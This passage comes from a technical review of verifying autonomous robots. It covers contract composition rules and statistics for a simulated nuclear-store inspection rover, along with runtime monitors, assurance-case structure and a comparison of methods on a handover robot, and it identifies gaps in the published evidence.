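| Agent (*A*) | The status is red, orange or green | The next-waypoint, inspection and exit guarantees |

The side condition is that the guarantees of Navigation and Radiation Sensor together imply the Agent's assumption:

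$$\vdash \forall i_A, o_N, o_R \cdot G_N(o_N) \wedge G_R(o_R) \Rightarrow \textit{radiationStatus} \in \{\textit{red}, \textit{orange}, \textit{green}\}$$

The proof takes one line, because the contracts define *radiationStatus* as a variable that can only have these three values. R3 then gives the system property:

$$\forall i_N, i_R, o_A \cdot (\exists!\, x, y \in \mathbb{R} \cdot \textit{position}(x,y) = \textit{true}) \wedge (0 \leq r) \Rightarrow \Diamond G_A(o_A)$$

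The symbol $\exists!$ means "there is exactly one". If the rover has exactly one estimated position and the radiation reading is not negative, the Agent eventually issues a command that satisfies its guarantees.

The definition of *radiationStatus* makes the side condition true whatever the other two nodes guarantee. A sensor that graded every reading as green would break its own contract and still satisfy the Agent's assumption. The derivation therefore uses the two nodes only to establish that the Agent receives input. Luckcuck and colleagues take the result to show that the Agent's guarantee depends on both nodes working correctly, but it is more modest than that. The nodes would matter more if the Agent's contract assumed, for example, that the status reflects the actual radiation at the waypoint.

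The premise about connections does not quite hold either. R3 requires the Agent's input to consist of the outputs of Navigation and Radiation Sensor, but the Agent also takes a waypoint map, which neither node produces. This does no harm here because the Agent's contract has no assumptions about the map. A program that checked the derivation would still reject this step until someone declared the map a constant.

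The rover also has four mission requirements, one of which is that it eventually inspects every waypoint unless high radiation ends the mission. Luckcuck and colleagues say the Agent's guarantees support this requirement, but the contracts do not imply it. Suppose the Agent sends the rover to waypoint 1 and the rover never moves. Navigation still meets its contract as long as it never reports arrival. The Agent also meets its contract, at least with the exit guarantee repaired, because none of its conditions for a new command is true. Every node has then met its contract, although the rover inspects nothing. To rule this out, Navigation's contract would need a further guarantee that the rover eventually reaches any reachable position the Agent sends it to.

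Another requirement is that the rover inspect each waypoint unless the radiation there is high, meaning red. The Agent's contract also treats orange as dangerous, so an orange reading of 130 sends the rover to the exit with waypoints left to inspect. That may be the safer choice, but someone has to change either the requirement or the contract before an assurance case can cite the contract as evidence for the requirement.

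### Conditions on using the rules

Luckcuck and colleagues exclude contracts that depend on each other in a circle. Suppose two nodes each guarantee to send a message once they have received one from the other. Both contracts hold even if neither node ever sends anything, so they don't prove that a message eventually arrives. The Jackal comes close to this because the Agent sends commands to Navigation and Navigation reports back to the Agent. The derivation avoids a circle because Navigation's contract assumes nothing about the commands. If Navigation's contract assumed sensible commands and the Agent's contract assumed accurate reports, the rules would no longer apply.

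Persistence can also be hard to reconcile with how a robot works. When the Jackal arrives at a waypoint, Navigation reports its position and the Agent replies with a command to inspect. If Navigation processes that command too, its guarantee makes the report of arrival false, since the current command is no longer to move there. But the report must stay true for the Agent to send the rover on after the inspection. If it stayed true indefinitely, the Agent would believe the rover was still at the old waypoint after it had driven away. An engineer therefore has to decide how long each output stays valid, and the rules have no notation for this.

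They have no notation for deadlines either. If developers later add time limits to the contracts, R1 would have to add up the delays along the chain, which it does not do now. The rules also give no probabilities, although other researchers have developed contracts that include them.

Luckcuck and colleagues omit the proofs that the rules are sound, calling the rules "simple and therefore transparently sound". The argument for R1 is short, but R3 is less transparent because its soundness depends on persistence. Someone who checked only the printed premises could apply R3 to a system where outputs expire. Engineers currently apply the rules by hand, and the team plans to automate this with a theorem prover. The tool Pacti composes contracts automatically and can work out what contract a missing component would need, but so far it handles only contracts written as linear inequalities.

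The rules assume that every node meets its contract. The connection between a contract and its evidence is informal, because someone reads the contract and decides which tests, proofs or model checks correspond to it. Luckcuck and colleagues chose this approach because a formal connection is often difficult or impossible, and an informal one lets engineers use any verification method. It also allows mistakes, as their demonstration of replacing a node shows.

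Engineers should be able to replace a node without repeating the derivation, provided that the new version meets the same contract. To demonstrate this, the team wrote a second version of the Agent in Dafny and proved conditions that they regard as corresponding to the contract. The next-waypoint guarantee requires a move from waypoint *i* to waypoint *i* + 1, but the Dafny condition requires only that the list of commands include a move to some waypoint. A program that sent the rover from waypoint 3 to waypoint 9 could satisfy it. The Dafny program may well choose the right waypoint, but the derivation needs the stronger guarantee, which the proof does not establish.

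### An earlier rover, verified from the top down

By comparison, Bourbouh and colleagues started with the system property and worked down when they built an inspection rover in 2021. They modelled the rover in Simulink, a tool in which engineers build executable designs from connected blocks. The rover explores a square grid, visits unusually hot locations and recharges when necessary. An analysis of what could go wrong led to three system requirements: the rover must not run out of battery, must not hit an obstacle, and must visit every hot location it can reach.

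The team broke these down into requirements for individual components and wrote them in FRET, a NASA tool that translates structured English into temporal logic. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), a later account of the work, gives the total as 28. Seven of them needed "for all" or "there exists", which FRET did not support, so the team used extra variables and added the missing parts in the next tool. The battery requirement was simple to write: "Navigation shall always satisfy battery > 0". FRET turned it into $H(\textit{battery} > 0)$, where *H* means "at every moment so far".

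Another tool, CoCoSim, attached the contracts to the Simulink model and translated it for the model checker Kind2, which could check whether the component contracts together implied the system requirement. The check succeeded for the battery requirement. Before each trip, the rover compares its charge with what it needs to reach its goal and return to the charger, and recharges first if the charge is too low. The result depends on the model's assumptions about how much power each movement uses, and the team planned for the rover to abort and return to the charger if those assumptions were wrong.

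The planner was harder to verify. The model checker Kind2 could not handle grids larger than four-by-four, so the team turned to the Event-B proof about a more abstract planner. Luckcuck and colleagues acknowledge that this may have sacrificed some accuracy. An engineer who uses the planner's contract in a derivation for a larger grid therefore also needs evidence that the Simulink planner behaves like the abstract one.

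Luckcuck and colleagues later applied their own rules to the same rover to see whether they could derive similar properties. They used R2 where the component that chooses goals sends its output to two planning components, and R3 where those two components and the battery monitor supply input to the hardware interface. They derived that the rover's plans avoid obstacles and that the rover recharges fully when required, but they could not derive that it never runs out of battery.

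The team describes the two battery properties as fairly closely related, and attributes the difference to CoCoSim, which made them state the stronger property in advance. The form of the rules is another obstacle, because they conclude that some guarantee *eventually* holds, and the guarantees contain no temporal operators. "The battery is never empty" is a claim about every moment. A rover that ran out of power in a corridor and had to be carried to the charger would eventually be fully charged, but it would have violated the requirement. Many other safety requirements, such as not hitting obstacles, also apply at every moment. The rules can show that a planner eventually produces a safe route, but not that the rover stays on it.

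Luckcuck and colleagues see an advantage in working upwards, because engineers can combine components that different teams developed and may discover system behaviour that nobody specified. This approach suits an existing robot whose designers left no formal requirements. An assurance case, however, begins with a claim about the whole system, so its author needs to know whether the contracts imply that claim. CoCoSim checks this directly, whereas with the rules the author has to derive what the contracts imply and then compare it with the claim.

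### How widely the method applies

To estimate how many systems the method could cover, Luckcuck and colleagues reviewed 56 papers on verifying autonomous systems from an earlier survey. They judged that their general approach would apply to the case studies in 20 papers, only three of which specifically involved ROS nodes. Another 20 described swarms or other distributed systems with an unspecified number of similar members, which the rules cannot represent. Four described systems that were not divided into modules. Luckcuck and colleagues classed ten as borderline. Nine of these involved fixed-size teams of robots or devices, which they expect an extended version of the method to handle by treating each member as a component.

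The figure of 20 is the team's own judgement from reading the papers. They did not write contracts or attempt derivations for those systems, so the count measures only how often a system has a suitable structure. How often the rules would yield a useful property remains untested. They plan to try the method on a larger and more complex system.

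## Review, simulation, model checking and proof on an inspection rover

The derivation for the Jackal assumes that each of the rover's four nodes meets its contract. To support this assumption, Luckcuck and colleagues reviewed the code of Localisation, ran test drives for Navigation, model-checked the Agent, and proved properties of the Radiation Sensor by hand. They also generated runtime monitors from the contracts as a safety net. The rover and the waste store existed only in the Gazebo simulator.

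### Reading the code of Localisation

The Localisation node represents a widely used ROS package that estimates the rover's position from its sensors. Its contract has no assumptions and guarantees that exactly one pair of coordinates is the estimated position. The team considered testing this in the simulation but saw little point, because the simulated sensors have no noise and return the same values whenever the rover is in the same place. The estimate would therefore stay the same even if the code handled noise badly.

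The team therefore reviewed the code and found that the node's message format can hold only one position at a time. This evidence is nearly conclusive because ROS enforces message formats, but the guarantee is very weak. A node that always published the coordinates of the entrance, wherever the rover was, would satisfy it.

The team also checked by reading the code that sensor noise does not change the position estimate while the rover stands still. Reading the code is less reliable for this check because the result depends on how the estimation algorithm behaves with particular settings and noise. Luckcuck and colleagues add that the node might need a short time to take several sensor readings before settling on one position.

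The paper treats the review as sufficient for its purposes but says that regulatory approval may need more. It suggests driving a physical robot along several routes in a safe test area and checking that the estimates converge within a set time. That trial would not test accuracy, because an estimate can converge on the wrong place. The engineers would also have to compare the estimates with surveyed positions, and someone would have to write the permitted error into the contract.

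### 47 drives with Navigation

Navigation stands for move_base, a ROS package that plans a path to given coordinates and drives the rover along it. For the test, the team wrote an agent that picked a random point in the store, drove there and stopped. If the point lay inside a tank or a pillar, the program picked another. The team then compared the goal with the rover's true position, which Gazebo can supply exactly. They report these results for 47 drives:

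- mean distance from the goal: 21.4 cm
- standard deviation: 4 mm
- best drive: 8 cm
- worst drive: 43 cm

They had set move_base to accept an error of 25 cm. The mean is within that tolerance, so they concluded that the node meets its contract.

The standard deviation cannot be right. The worst drive ended 21.6 cm above the mean and the best 13.4 cm below it. Even if the other 45 drives added nothing to the spread, the standard deviation would be at least

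$$\sqrt{\frac{21.6^2 + 13.4^2}{47}} \approx 3.7 \text{ cm}$$

The figure may be a misprint for 4 cm, which would fit the range. The error matters because Luckcuck and colleagues infer from the small figure that the rover nearly always stops about 21 cm from its goal.

The mean is also the wrong statistic for this contract because the tolerance applies to each drive. The worst drive was off by 43 cm, 18 cm more than the 25 cm allowed. If move_base applies the 25 cm to each coordinate separately, the rover could stop up to 35 cm away along the diagonal, which is still less than 43 cm. At least one of the 47 drives therefore failed.

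The team picked the goals at random, so the drives can support a statistical claim. Suppose the worst drive was the only failure. The one-sided 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate *p* is then the value at which one failure or none in 47 drives would have a probability of only 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^{47} + 47p(1-p)^{46} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.097$$

The evidence is thus compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.7 percent. The paper does not report how many drives ended beyond 25 cm, and a few more could have done so even with a standard deviation of 4 cm. With three failures, the bound would rise to about 16 percent.

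A full mission has 13 drives, one to each waypoint and one back to the exit. If drives fail independently at the observed rate of one in 47, about 24 percent of missions will include at least one stop outside the tolerance. At the upper bound on the failure rate, almost three quarters will. Whether that matters depends on the task. A radiation reading taken 43 cm from the intended spot may still be usable, but the same error beside a tank could cause a collision. To show with 95 percent confidence that at most 1 percent of drives fail, the team would need 299 drives without a failure, or 473 with one.

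These bounds apply to random points in a simulated store with noise-free sensors. The mission uses 12 fixed waypoints, some of which may be harder to reach than a typical point, and real sensors would probably make the errors larger.

The test also does not match the contract, because Navigation's guarantee refers to the *estimated* position and the team measured the *true* one. On the worst drive, the controller may have stopped because the estimated position was within 25 cm of the goal, in which case Localisation was wrong by at least 18 cm. Or the controller may have ended the drive early and correctly reported a failure. To tell these apart, an engineer would have to log the estimated position and Navigation's report along with the true position.

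The contract, read literally, also requires the estimated coordinates to equal the goal exactly, which a rover will almost never achieve. It needs to state the tolerance, for example as a distance of at most 25 cm between estimate and goal. The 47 drives are still valuable to an assurance case because they are the study's only evidence about where the rover actually goes.

### Model checking the Agent

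The Agent is a Gwendolen program, like the one on Curiosity, and the team again used the model checker AJPF. The contract refers to coordinates, which AJPF's property language does not handle well, so the team replaced them with waypoint numbers. "The rover is at the coordinates of waypoint 4" became "the agent believes it is going to 4, and believes that move_base has reported success". A command to move to waypoint 5 became the belief that the rover is going to 5. As on Curiosity, the team split each guarantee into one property per waypoint, and "there is no next waypoint" became "the rover is at waypoint 12". The results therefore hold for a mission with 12 waypoints, and a longer mission would need a new check.

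For the guarantee that the Agent inspects each waypoint, the team first verified this property for each *i* from 1 to 12, where *danger* is short for a belief that the radiation is orange or red:

$$\Box\big(\mathcal{B}\,\textit{going}(i) \wedge \mathcal{B}\,\textit{success} \wedge \neg\mathcal{B}\,\textit{danger} \wedge \neg\mathcal{B}\,\textit{going}(0) \;\Rightarrow\; \Diamond D\,\textit{inspect}\big)$$

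*D* marks the agent's most recent action. The formula means that after a safe arrival at waypoint *i*, the agent eventually performs the action "inspect". That action has no waypoint number in the program, so if the rover drove past waypoint 4 without inspecting it, the inspection at waypoint 5 would satisfy the property for waypoint 4. On a mission without dangerous radiation, a program that inspected only the twelfth waypoint would satisfy all 12 properties.

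Luckcuck and colleagues noticed this and verified a second version. The program adds a belief *inspected(i)* after each inspection, and the new property requires the agent to eventually hold that belief. The formula in the paper omits the waypoint number and reads "believes *inspect*", but the accompanying text makes the intention clear. An assurance case would need the correct formula and a record that AJPF checked it.

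The repaired property still concerns the agent's own record of what it has inspected. In the contract, the Radiation Sensor reports that a waypoint has been inspected, but in the program the agent adds that belief itself immediately after issuing the "inspect" action. If the sensor node had crashed and did not carry out the command, the agent could still record the waypoint as inspected and drive on. Making the belief depend on a confirmation from the sensor would bring the program closer to the contract.

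Another of the properties is true of any program, so verifying it shows nothing about the agent. For the guarantee about moving on to the next waypoint, the team used the same conditions for each *i* from 0 to 11. When *i* is 0, the conditions require the agent both to believe and not to believe that it is going to waypoint 0, which is impossible. This does no harm here, because the rover has no reason to move on after returning to the exit, but a count of verified properties would still include this one.

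The properties also apply only after successful moves. When move_base reports a failure, the listed plan prints "Failure" and does nothing else. A rover blocked on its way to waypoint 3 could therefore stay stuck indefinitely without violating any of the waypoint properties. The contracts have the same gap, and the model checking does not close it.

### A hand proof for the Radiation Sensor

The team modelled the Radiation Sensor as a short program that reads the radiation at waypoint *i* and grades it by the contract's thresholds of 120 and 250. They proved its properties in Hoare logic, a system for reasoning about programs one statement at a time. A claim in this logic has the form {*P*} *S* {*Q*}: if *P* is true before program *S* runs, and *S* finishes, then *Q* is true afterwards. For orange, the claim is

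$$\{120 \leq \textit{radiation\_at}(i) < 250\}\; S \;\{\textit{output} = \textit{orange}\}$$

The proof follows the program step by step. After the first statement, the variable *input* holds the reading, so it lies between 120 and 250. The check for *input* below 120 fails, which rules out green. The next check, for *input* below 250, succeeds, so the program sets the output to orange. This argument covers every reading in the range, and the program always finishes because it has no loops.

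The proof does not show whether the actual sensor node behaves like the model, and parts of the written record do not match the contract. The proofs in the paper's appendix use thresholds of 10 and 20, while the contract uses 120 and 250. The argument works with either pair, so the conclusion still holds, but no tool compared the proof with the contract. The contract's English summary also describes the assumption as a reading "less than or equal to 0", while the formula requires a reading of at least 0. Luckcuck and colleagues intend contracts to guide testers, and a tester who relied on the English would try the wrong values.

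The proof doesn't really cover the guarantee that the node marks waypoint *i* as inspected. The team matched this guarantee to the claim that the program's input is always the radiation level at *i*, but the model has no variable that records an inspection. An engineer could cover much of this by testing the real code with readings of 119.9, 120, 249.9 and 250, and checking both the grade and the confirmation.

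### Turning guarantees into monitors

The evidence so far dates from before the mission. To check the contracts while the rover runs, Luckcuck and colleagues wrote VANDA, a tool that turns RCL contracts into monitors for ROSMonitoring. VANDA reads a contract, extracts the node's name, its topics and its guarantees, and translates each guarantee into the Runtime Monitoring Language (RML). For an implication, it uses the fact that "if *a* then *b*" is equivalent to "not *a*, or *b*". The inspection guarantee becomes

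$$\neg\textit{at}(x,y) \,\vee\, \neg\textit{wayP}(x,y,i) \,\vee\, \textit{inspected}(i) \,\vee\, \textit{command}(\textit{inspect}, i)$$

The monitor checks repeatedly throughout the run that if the rover is at waypoint *i* and has not yet inspected it, the command is to inspect it.

ROSMonitoring divides the work between a monitor and an oracle. As Ferrando and colleagues explain, the monitor is an automatically generated ROS node that collects messages, converts them to a standard text format and passes them to the oracle. The oracle, a separate program, checks them against the property and returns a verdict. To block bad messages, the tool renames the topic on one side of the connection, so that only the monitor can pass messages between sender and receiver. The configuration for the Jackal's Agent uses logging instead of blocking.

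Monitors need only messages, so engineers can attach them to components whose code they cannot inspect. *Extending Attack-Fault Trees with Runtime Verification* (2022), which uses a simulation of the same rover, treats the implementation as a black box. The Agent required more work because it did not publish its beliefs. Luckcuck and colleagues added code to publish them, including the belief about which waypoint the rover is at. The monitor then compares the Agent's commands with this belief.

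The translation is not entirely faithful. The RML printed for the next-waypoint guarantee replaces the number of the current waypoint with a wildcard and omits the condition that the rover has inspected that waypoint, so the check does not require waypoint 4 to follow waypoint 3. The check for the exit guarantee covers only dangerous radiation and omits the case where no waypoints remain. This omission happens to remove the contradiction in the contract's exit guarantee, but it also means that the monitor and the contract are different specifications.

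The monitors also differ from the contracts in timing. A contract requires a correct output *eventually*, and no finite run can violate that, because the output might still come. *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (Ghaffari Saadat, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes a third verdict for such cases, "insufficient information", beside "satisfied" and "violated". For a drone's battery system, it sets deadlines instead, such as a status report within 100 time steps of the reading. The Jackal's monitors drop "eventually" and check the messages as they arrive. They can therefore report violations, but they could also flag a message published just after the rover arrives, before the Agent has had time to command an inspection.

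The order of messages also affects the monitor's verdicts. In the battery system, reports of the battery's status often reached the monitor before the readings they described, which caused frequent wrong verdicts in every run. Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues fixed the problem by holding messages back until every monitored channel had one waiting, then releasing the earliest. The verdicts became accurate, but some messages were held for a long time until one arrived on a rarely used channel. The Jackal avoids this because all the data for its monitors travel on one topic, where messages normally arrive in order.

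### Finding the cause of a violation

VANDA translates guarantees and ignores assumptions. Luckcuck and colleagues say that checking assumptions again would be redundant, because the composition rules already require each node's assumption to follow from the guarantees of the nodes that supply its input. They add that fewer checks mean less overhead.

A monitor that checks only the guarantee gives a less informative alarm. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Graebener, Incer and Murray, 2025) distinguishes three states of a contract. It is *active* when the assumption and guarantee both hold, *fail* when the assumption holds but the guarantee does not, and *idle* when the assumption does not hold. Only *fail* means that the component is at fault, and a monitor that checks only the guarantee cannot distinguish *fail* from *idle*.

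Suppose a programmer changes the Radiation Sensor to send "amber" instead of "orange", and the Agent ignores the unfamiliar word and drives on. The Agent's monitor treats any status other than green as dangerous, so it reports that the Agent should have headed for the exit. But the Agent's contract doesn't apply, because it assumes the status is one of the three agreed words. The Radiation Sensor's monitor should also raise an alarm, and an engineer who sees both can trace the fault to the sensor. Luckcuck and colleagues have this situation in mind when they argue that monitoring guarantees is enough for connected software nodes.

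Inputs from the physical world have no such second alarm. The Radiation Sensor assumes a reading of at least 0, and no node guarantees it. If a damaged detector returns −5, the model program grades it green, since −5 is below 120. The guarantee's grading conditions apply only to readings of 0 or more, so −5 satisfies them whatever the grade. The monitor therefore reports no violation, and the rover carries on with a broken detector. On Curiosity, Cardoso and colleagues monitored the assumption that radiation readings are never negative, and the same check on the Jackal would take one line. Luckcuck and colleagues acknowledge the gap and list assumption monitors as future work.

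Graebener and colleagues trace faults more systematically by extending Pacti to record which parts of the component contracts contribute to each system guarantee. When an engineer sees in a log that a system guarantee failed, they can check just those parts for a component whose assumptions held but whose guarantee did not. The method cannot find a fault that has not yet caused a system guarantee to fail.

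An assumption monitor can miss a violation. In *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) describe a program that calculates the distance travelled from a list of GPS points, one per line. If the sender leaves out the line breaks, one version of the program reads the first point and discards the rest. The values it reads are within the permitted range, so the monitor raises no alarm even though the distance is wrong. A count of the points at the end of the file would have exposed the error.

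### The cost of monitoring

Luckcuck and colleagues timed the rover with and without monitors, averaged the results over 30 runs, and found the overhead negligible. In these runs the rover encountered dangerous radiation at waypoint 7 and returned to the exit, so the measurements do not include waypoints 8 to 12. There is little reason to expect a different overhead there. The runs tested speed, and the paper does not report how many violations the monitors found or missed.

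Monitors may slow busier robots more. In a stress test by Ferrando and colleagues, ten nodes exchanged messages at increasing rates. At a total of 1,000 messages a second, the monitors made practically no difference. At 5,000, a single monitor added about 270 percent to the running time, while ten monitors, one for each topic, added about 9 percent. At 10,000, even ten could not keep up. The bottleneck was the connection to the oracle, which handles messages one at a time to preserve their order.

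Delays also make alarms less useful. At the middle rate, messages could wait up to five seconds. A rover moving at half a metre per second would travel 2.5 metres in that time. An assurance case that relies on a monitor to stop the rover therefore needs that rover's reaction time, measured under its heaviest message load.

### Messages that are plausible but false

A monitor has no independent access to the store. Suppose Localisation drifts and places the rover at waypoint 4 when it is two metres away. Localisation still gives exactly one estimated position, as the contract requires. Navigation reports arrival, the Agent orders an inspection, and the Radiation Sensor grades a low reading as green. Every guarantee holds, the log records an inspection of waypoint 4, and a leak there goes unnoticed.

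A monitor can catch this only if it has a second source of information about the same fact. *A ROS Adapter for RTLola* (2025) describes a monitor on board an unmanned aircraft that cross-validates data to reduce false detections of people near the landing site. On the Jackal, engineers could compare the estimated position with the distance the wheels have turned, or fit a second radiation detector. The two sources should fail for different reasons, because two detectors with the same calibration error would agree on a wrong reading.

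The simulation allows a better comparison because Gazebo tracks the rover's true position at all times. A monitor that reads this position could record how often the estimate is wrong by more than 25 cm during full missions. This would not work in a real store, but it would give the assurance case a measured error rate for Localisation if someone first added realistic noise to the sensors.

### What a nuclear regulator would need

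In the UK, the operator of such a rover would have to satisfy the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which applies the same principles to AI as to any other technology. According to ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), which is not a formal regulatory position, an operator's safety case has to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. *Regulatory sandboxing* acknowledges that there is no recognised consensus on how to assure AI, and suggests that extra protective measures may be appropriate in early operation, until people understand the risks better.

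For the Jackal, such measures could include keeping people out of the store during missions and having an operator ready to stop the rover. Some gaps in the evidence are also easy to close. A monitor for negative readings takes minutes to write, and a few hundred more simulated drives mainly require computer time, so an operator would find it hard to justify omitting them. Physical trials take more effort, but work on the models cannot replace them.

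| Node | Evidence | Strength of claim | What a regulator would probably need as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Code review | Judged; nearly certain that each message holds one position, but no evidence of accuracy | A limit on the error in the contract; trials with real sensors and surveyed positions |
| Navigation | 47 simulated drives | Statistical; at most 9.7% of drives end outside the tolerance, at 95% confidence, if only one did | A tolerance in the contract; the number of failed drives; several hundred drives between the real waypoints, with sensor noise; physical trials |
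| Agent | Model checking of the program | Universal for a mission with 12 waypoints, but about the agent's beliefs | The corrected inspection property; confirmation of each inspection by the sensor; a plan for failed moves |
| Radiation Sensor | Hand proof | Universal, for a model of the program | A machine-checked proof with the contract's thresholds; tests of the real code; calibration of the detector |
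| All four | Runtime monitors | Observed, for each run | Monitors for assumptions about the physical world; a second source for position and radiation; a measured reaction time |

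## Building the assurance case from the separate results

To get the Jackal approved, an operator would have to turn the evidence about its four nodes into one argument. A small case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) might look like this, with each indent standing for one step down the diagram:

- G1 (goal): In the simulated store, the rover inspects all 12 waypoints, or drives to the exit after an orange or red reading.
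  - C1 (context): The Gazebo model of the store, the waypoint map and the radiation thresholds.
  - A1 (assumption): Nothing else in the store moves during a mission.
  - S1 (strategy): Argue over the four nodes and over how they work together.
    - G2: Localisation's estimate stays close to the true position.
      - Sn1 (solution): The code review.
    - G3: Navigation takes the rover to within 25 cm of every destination.
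      - Sn2: The log of 47 test drives.
    - G4: The Agent gives the right command at every step.
      - Sn3: The model checker's report for 12 waypoints.
    - G5: The Radiation Sensor grades every reading correctly.
      - G5.1: The model program grades every reading correctly.
        - Sn4: The hand proof.
      - G5.2: The model program matches the code on the rover.
      - G5.3: The proof method is sound, and nobody made a mistake in using it.
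      - G5.4: The proved property says what the contract's author meant.
      - G5.5: The detector never sends a negative reading.
    - G6: If G2 to G5 are true, then G1 is true.

Writing out the goals shows where the evidence falls short. The code review established only that each message holds one position, so Sn1 does not support G2. One of the 47 drives ended 43 cm from its destination, so G3 is false as written. The author would have to replace "every destination" in G3 with a success rate, and could then no longer claim in G1 that the rover always succeeds.

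G5.2 to G5.5 are side claims, which connect a verification result to the goal above it. Authors often leave them out, which makes the hand proof seem to support G5 directly. The other branches also need side claims, which differ from node to node. The Agent's model checker ran the actual program, so no separate model of the Agent has to match the code, but the checker's representation of the Agent's surroundings still has to match the store. The test drives used the real navigation software in a simulated world, so that branch needs a claim that Gazebo's physics and sensors are realistic enough.

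Tools can also be wrong. Webster and colleagues list numerical approximation and unknown bugs in third-party software among the reasons verification results may disagree. Yan and colleagues describe work by Šljivo and colleagues on reusable arguments about tools, which record a tool's assumptions and guarantees, and when it applies.

Environment assumptions also set the scope of the case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives the example of a company that builds a system on a Gemini 2.5 agent. The company assures its own configured version of the agent, and lists the underlying model, the internet and the legal environment as things the case relies on but does not assure.

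G6 is easy to overlook because the layout of the diagram suggests it. For the Jackal, G6 is false if G2 to G5 mean only that each node meets its contract, since a rover that never moves can satisfy all four. A composition rule could supply the evidence for G6 once the contracts are strengthened.

### Division and corroboration

Each verification method used on the Jackal covers a different part of the system, as in Cardoso and colleagues' work on Curiosity. The top claim depends on all the results, and no result checks another.

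In corroboration, several methods test the same claim, and if their results disagree, at least one of them contains a mistake. Webster and colleagues applied this approach to BERT 2, a humanoid upper-body robot that hands parts to a person assembling a table. The robot holds out an object and waits for the person to look at it, take hold of it and pull gently. It lets go only if its gaze, location and pressure sensors all register these actions. At least 95 percent of handovers had to succeed for factory use, and at least 60 percent for use in a research laboratory.

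| Method | First success rate | Main errors in the model | Rate after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking with PRISM | 100% | The robot never dropped the object and could repeat sensor readings until they were right | 88.0% |
| Simulation in Gazebo | 80% of 100 runs | The robot dropped the object too often, and its sensors never missed the person | 87.8% of 500 runs |
| Trials with ten volunteers | 88% of 100 handovers | | |

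The first PRISM result met the factory requirement. In the model, each sensor had a 95 percent chance of being right, but the robot could take new readings for up to 100 seconds, so almost every handover eventually succeeded. In the simulation, the robot sometimes dropped the object, a failure the PRISM model did not include. The team then tested the real robot, which dropped the object in three of 100 attempts to grasp and carry it, far less often than the simulated robot did.

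In the trials with volunteers, 12 handovers failed. The robot lost its grip in two, the pressure sensor missed a gentle pull in seven, and the location sensor lost track of the object in three. The team adjusted the simulator to produce similar failures. Entering the measured sensor failure rates into PRISM made almost no difference at first, because the rates were per handover but the model applied them to each reading. With one reading per sensor, the success rate fell to 90.0 percent, and including grip failures lowered it further to 88.2 percent.

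The last correction came from the simulator. In one of the 500 runs, the control code crashed because it could not connect to the motion planner and had no instructions for that situation. The crash never occurred in the trials, but Webster and colleagues added it to the PRISM model as a precaution.

The close agreement at the end is weaker evidence than it looks. The final PRISM result is the product of four success rates, for the pressure sensor, the location sensor, the grip and the planner:

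$$\frac{91}{98} \times \frac{95}{98} \times 0.98 \times 0.998 \approx 0.880$$

The first three rates come from the same trials that the result is supposed to corroborate. Webster and colleagues report a combined figure of 87.9 percent, plus or minus 0.1. The trials alone give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 80 to 94 percent for the success rate. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because two of the ten volunteers accounted for seven of the twelve failures. New trials with other people would be a better test of the corrected models.

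The early disagreement was more valuable, but it depended partly on luck. If the simulated robot had dropped the object in 3 percent of runs, like the real one, the simulation would have given a success rate of about 97 percent, and both methods would have wrongly shown that the robot met the factory requirement. Corroboration works only when the methods do not share mistakes, so Webster and colleagues warn against running model checking and tests on a single formal model.

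Agreement can also hide a gap shared by all the methods. One safety requirement was that the robot must not release the object if the person is not ready. None of the three methods tested this situation, because the person in the PRISM model, the simulated person and the volunteers were always ready. An assurance case could still cite two of the methods as agreeing, since PRISM gave the requirement a probability of 1 and the simulation passed all 53 cases it checked. The number of cases checked in simulation is exactly the number of times that a sensor missed the ready person's pull or hand in the 500 runs.

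Corroborating the verification results for the Jackal's Agent would take little effort. Engineers could run full missions in Gazebo, block the rover's path in some of them, and record whether it inspects every waypoint. These runs would immediately show if the rover got stuck after a failed move, which the model checker's properties don't cover because they apply only after successful moves.

### Generating evidence from requirements

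Yan and colleagues at the University of York automated part of the work of keeping a case up to date, for software modelled in RoboChart, a language in which engineers draw a robot's behaviour as state machines. Their workflow has four steps:

1. An engineer rewrites a requirement in controlled English, using one of nine templates, and links it to a claim in the assurance case.
2. A program turns the requirement into a formal assertion.
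3. The model checkers FDR or PRISM, or the theorem prover Isabelle, check the assertion against the RoboChart model.
4. Another program attaches the result to the claim and removes any older result. It also records failures, so the case does not go on citing an outdated success.

The team tried the workflow on four robots. For a mail robot, PRISM verified three requirements about its battery and getting stuck. For a paint-spraying robot, FDR checked that the controller switches off high voltage when its power supply fails. Isabelle proved that the safety monitor of an underwater vehicle never deadlocks, which FDR could not check because the model contains real numbers. For a robot that unscrews laptop screens, FDR checked four properties of its software. The models were small, with 5 to 25 states, and each study had at most four assertions.

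The automatic steps, apart from the verification itself, took less than 0.7 seconds per robot. Filling in a template took 5 to 10 minutes per requirement. The team estimates that this replaces 3 to 10 minutes of writing an assertion by hand and 1 to 2 minutes of updating the assurance case. An engineer therefore saves little time on the first pass and benefits mainly when the model changes and the checks have to run again.

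The templates do not guarantee that a property matches what the engineer meant. One of them reads "When *X* occurs, *Y* shall also be seen", which Yan and colleagues explain as *Y* eventually following *X*. For the paint-spraying robot, *X* is the loss of power and *Y* is a command that sets the voltage to 0. The generated assertion compares traces, the sequences of events that a process can perform. After the loss of power, it allows the next event to be only another power-loss message or the command to set the voltage to 0, but it does not require either. A controller that froze when the power failed would therefore pass without ever sending the command, even though the requirement was meant to prevent the voltage from staying high. FDR can also check what a process may refuse to do, and such a check would catch the frozen controller.

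Yan and colleagues compared the generated assertions with assertions experts had written for earlier studies, and found that the two sets gave the same verdicts. This is good evidence that the generator works as designed, but the comparison would not reveal a misunderstanding reflected in both sets.

The step from the verified requirements to the top claim also remains a matter of judgement. The mail robot's top requirement is that it delivers the mail. One supporting requirement is that the probability of running out of power at any given office is below 0.5. A robot that always ran out of power, but was equally likely to do so at each of the eight offices away from the charger, would satisfy this requirement, because the probability at each office would be one in eight. Another supporting requirement is that there is at least one path on which the robot does not get stuck, which is true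 even of a robot that nearly always gets stuck.

### Regenerating the argument when results change

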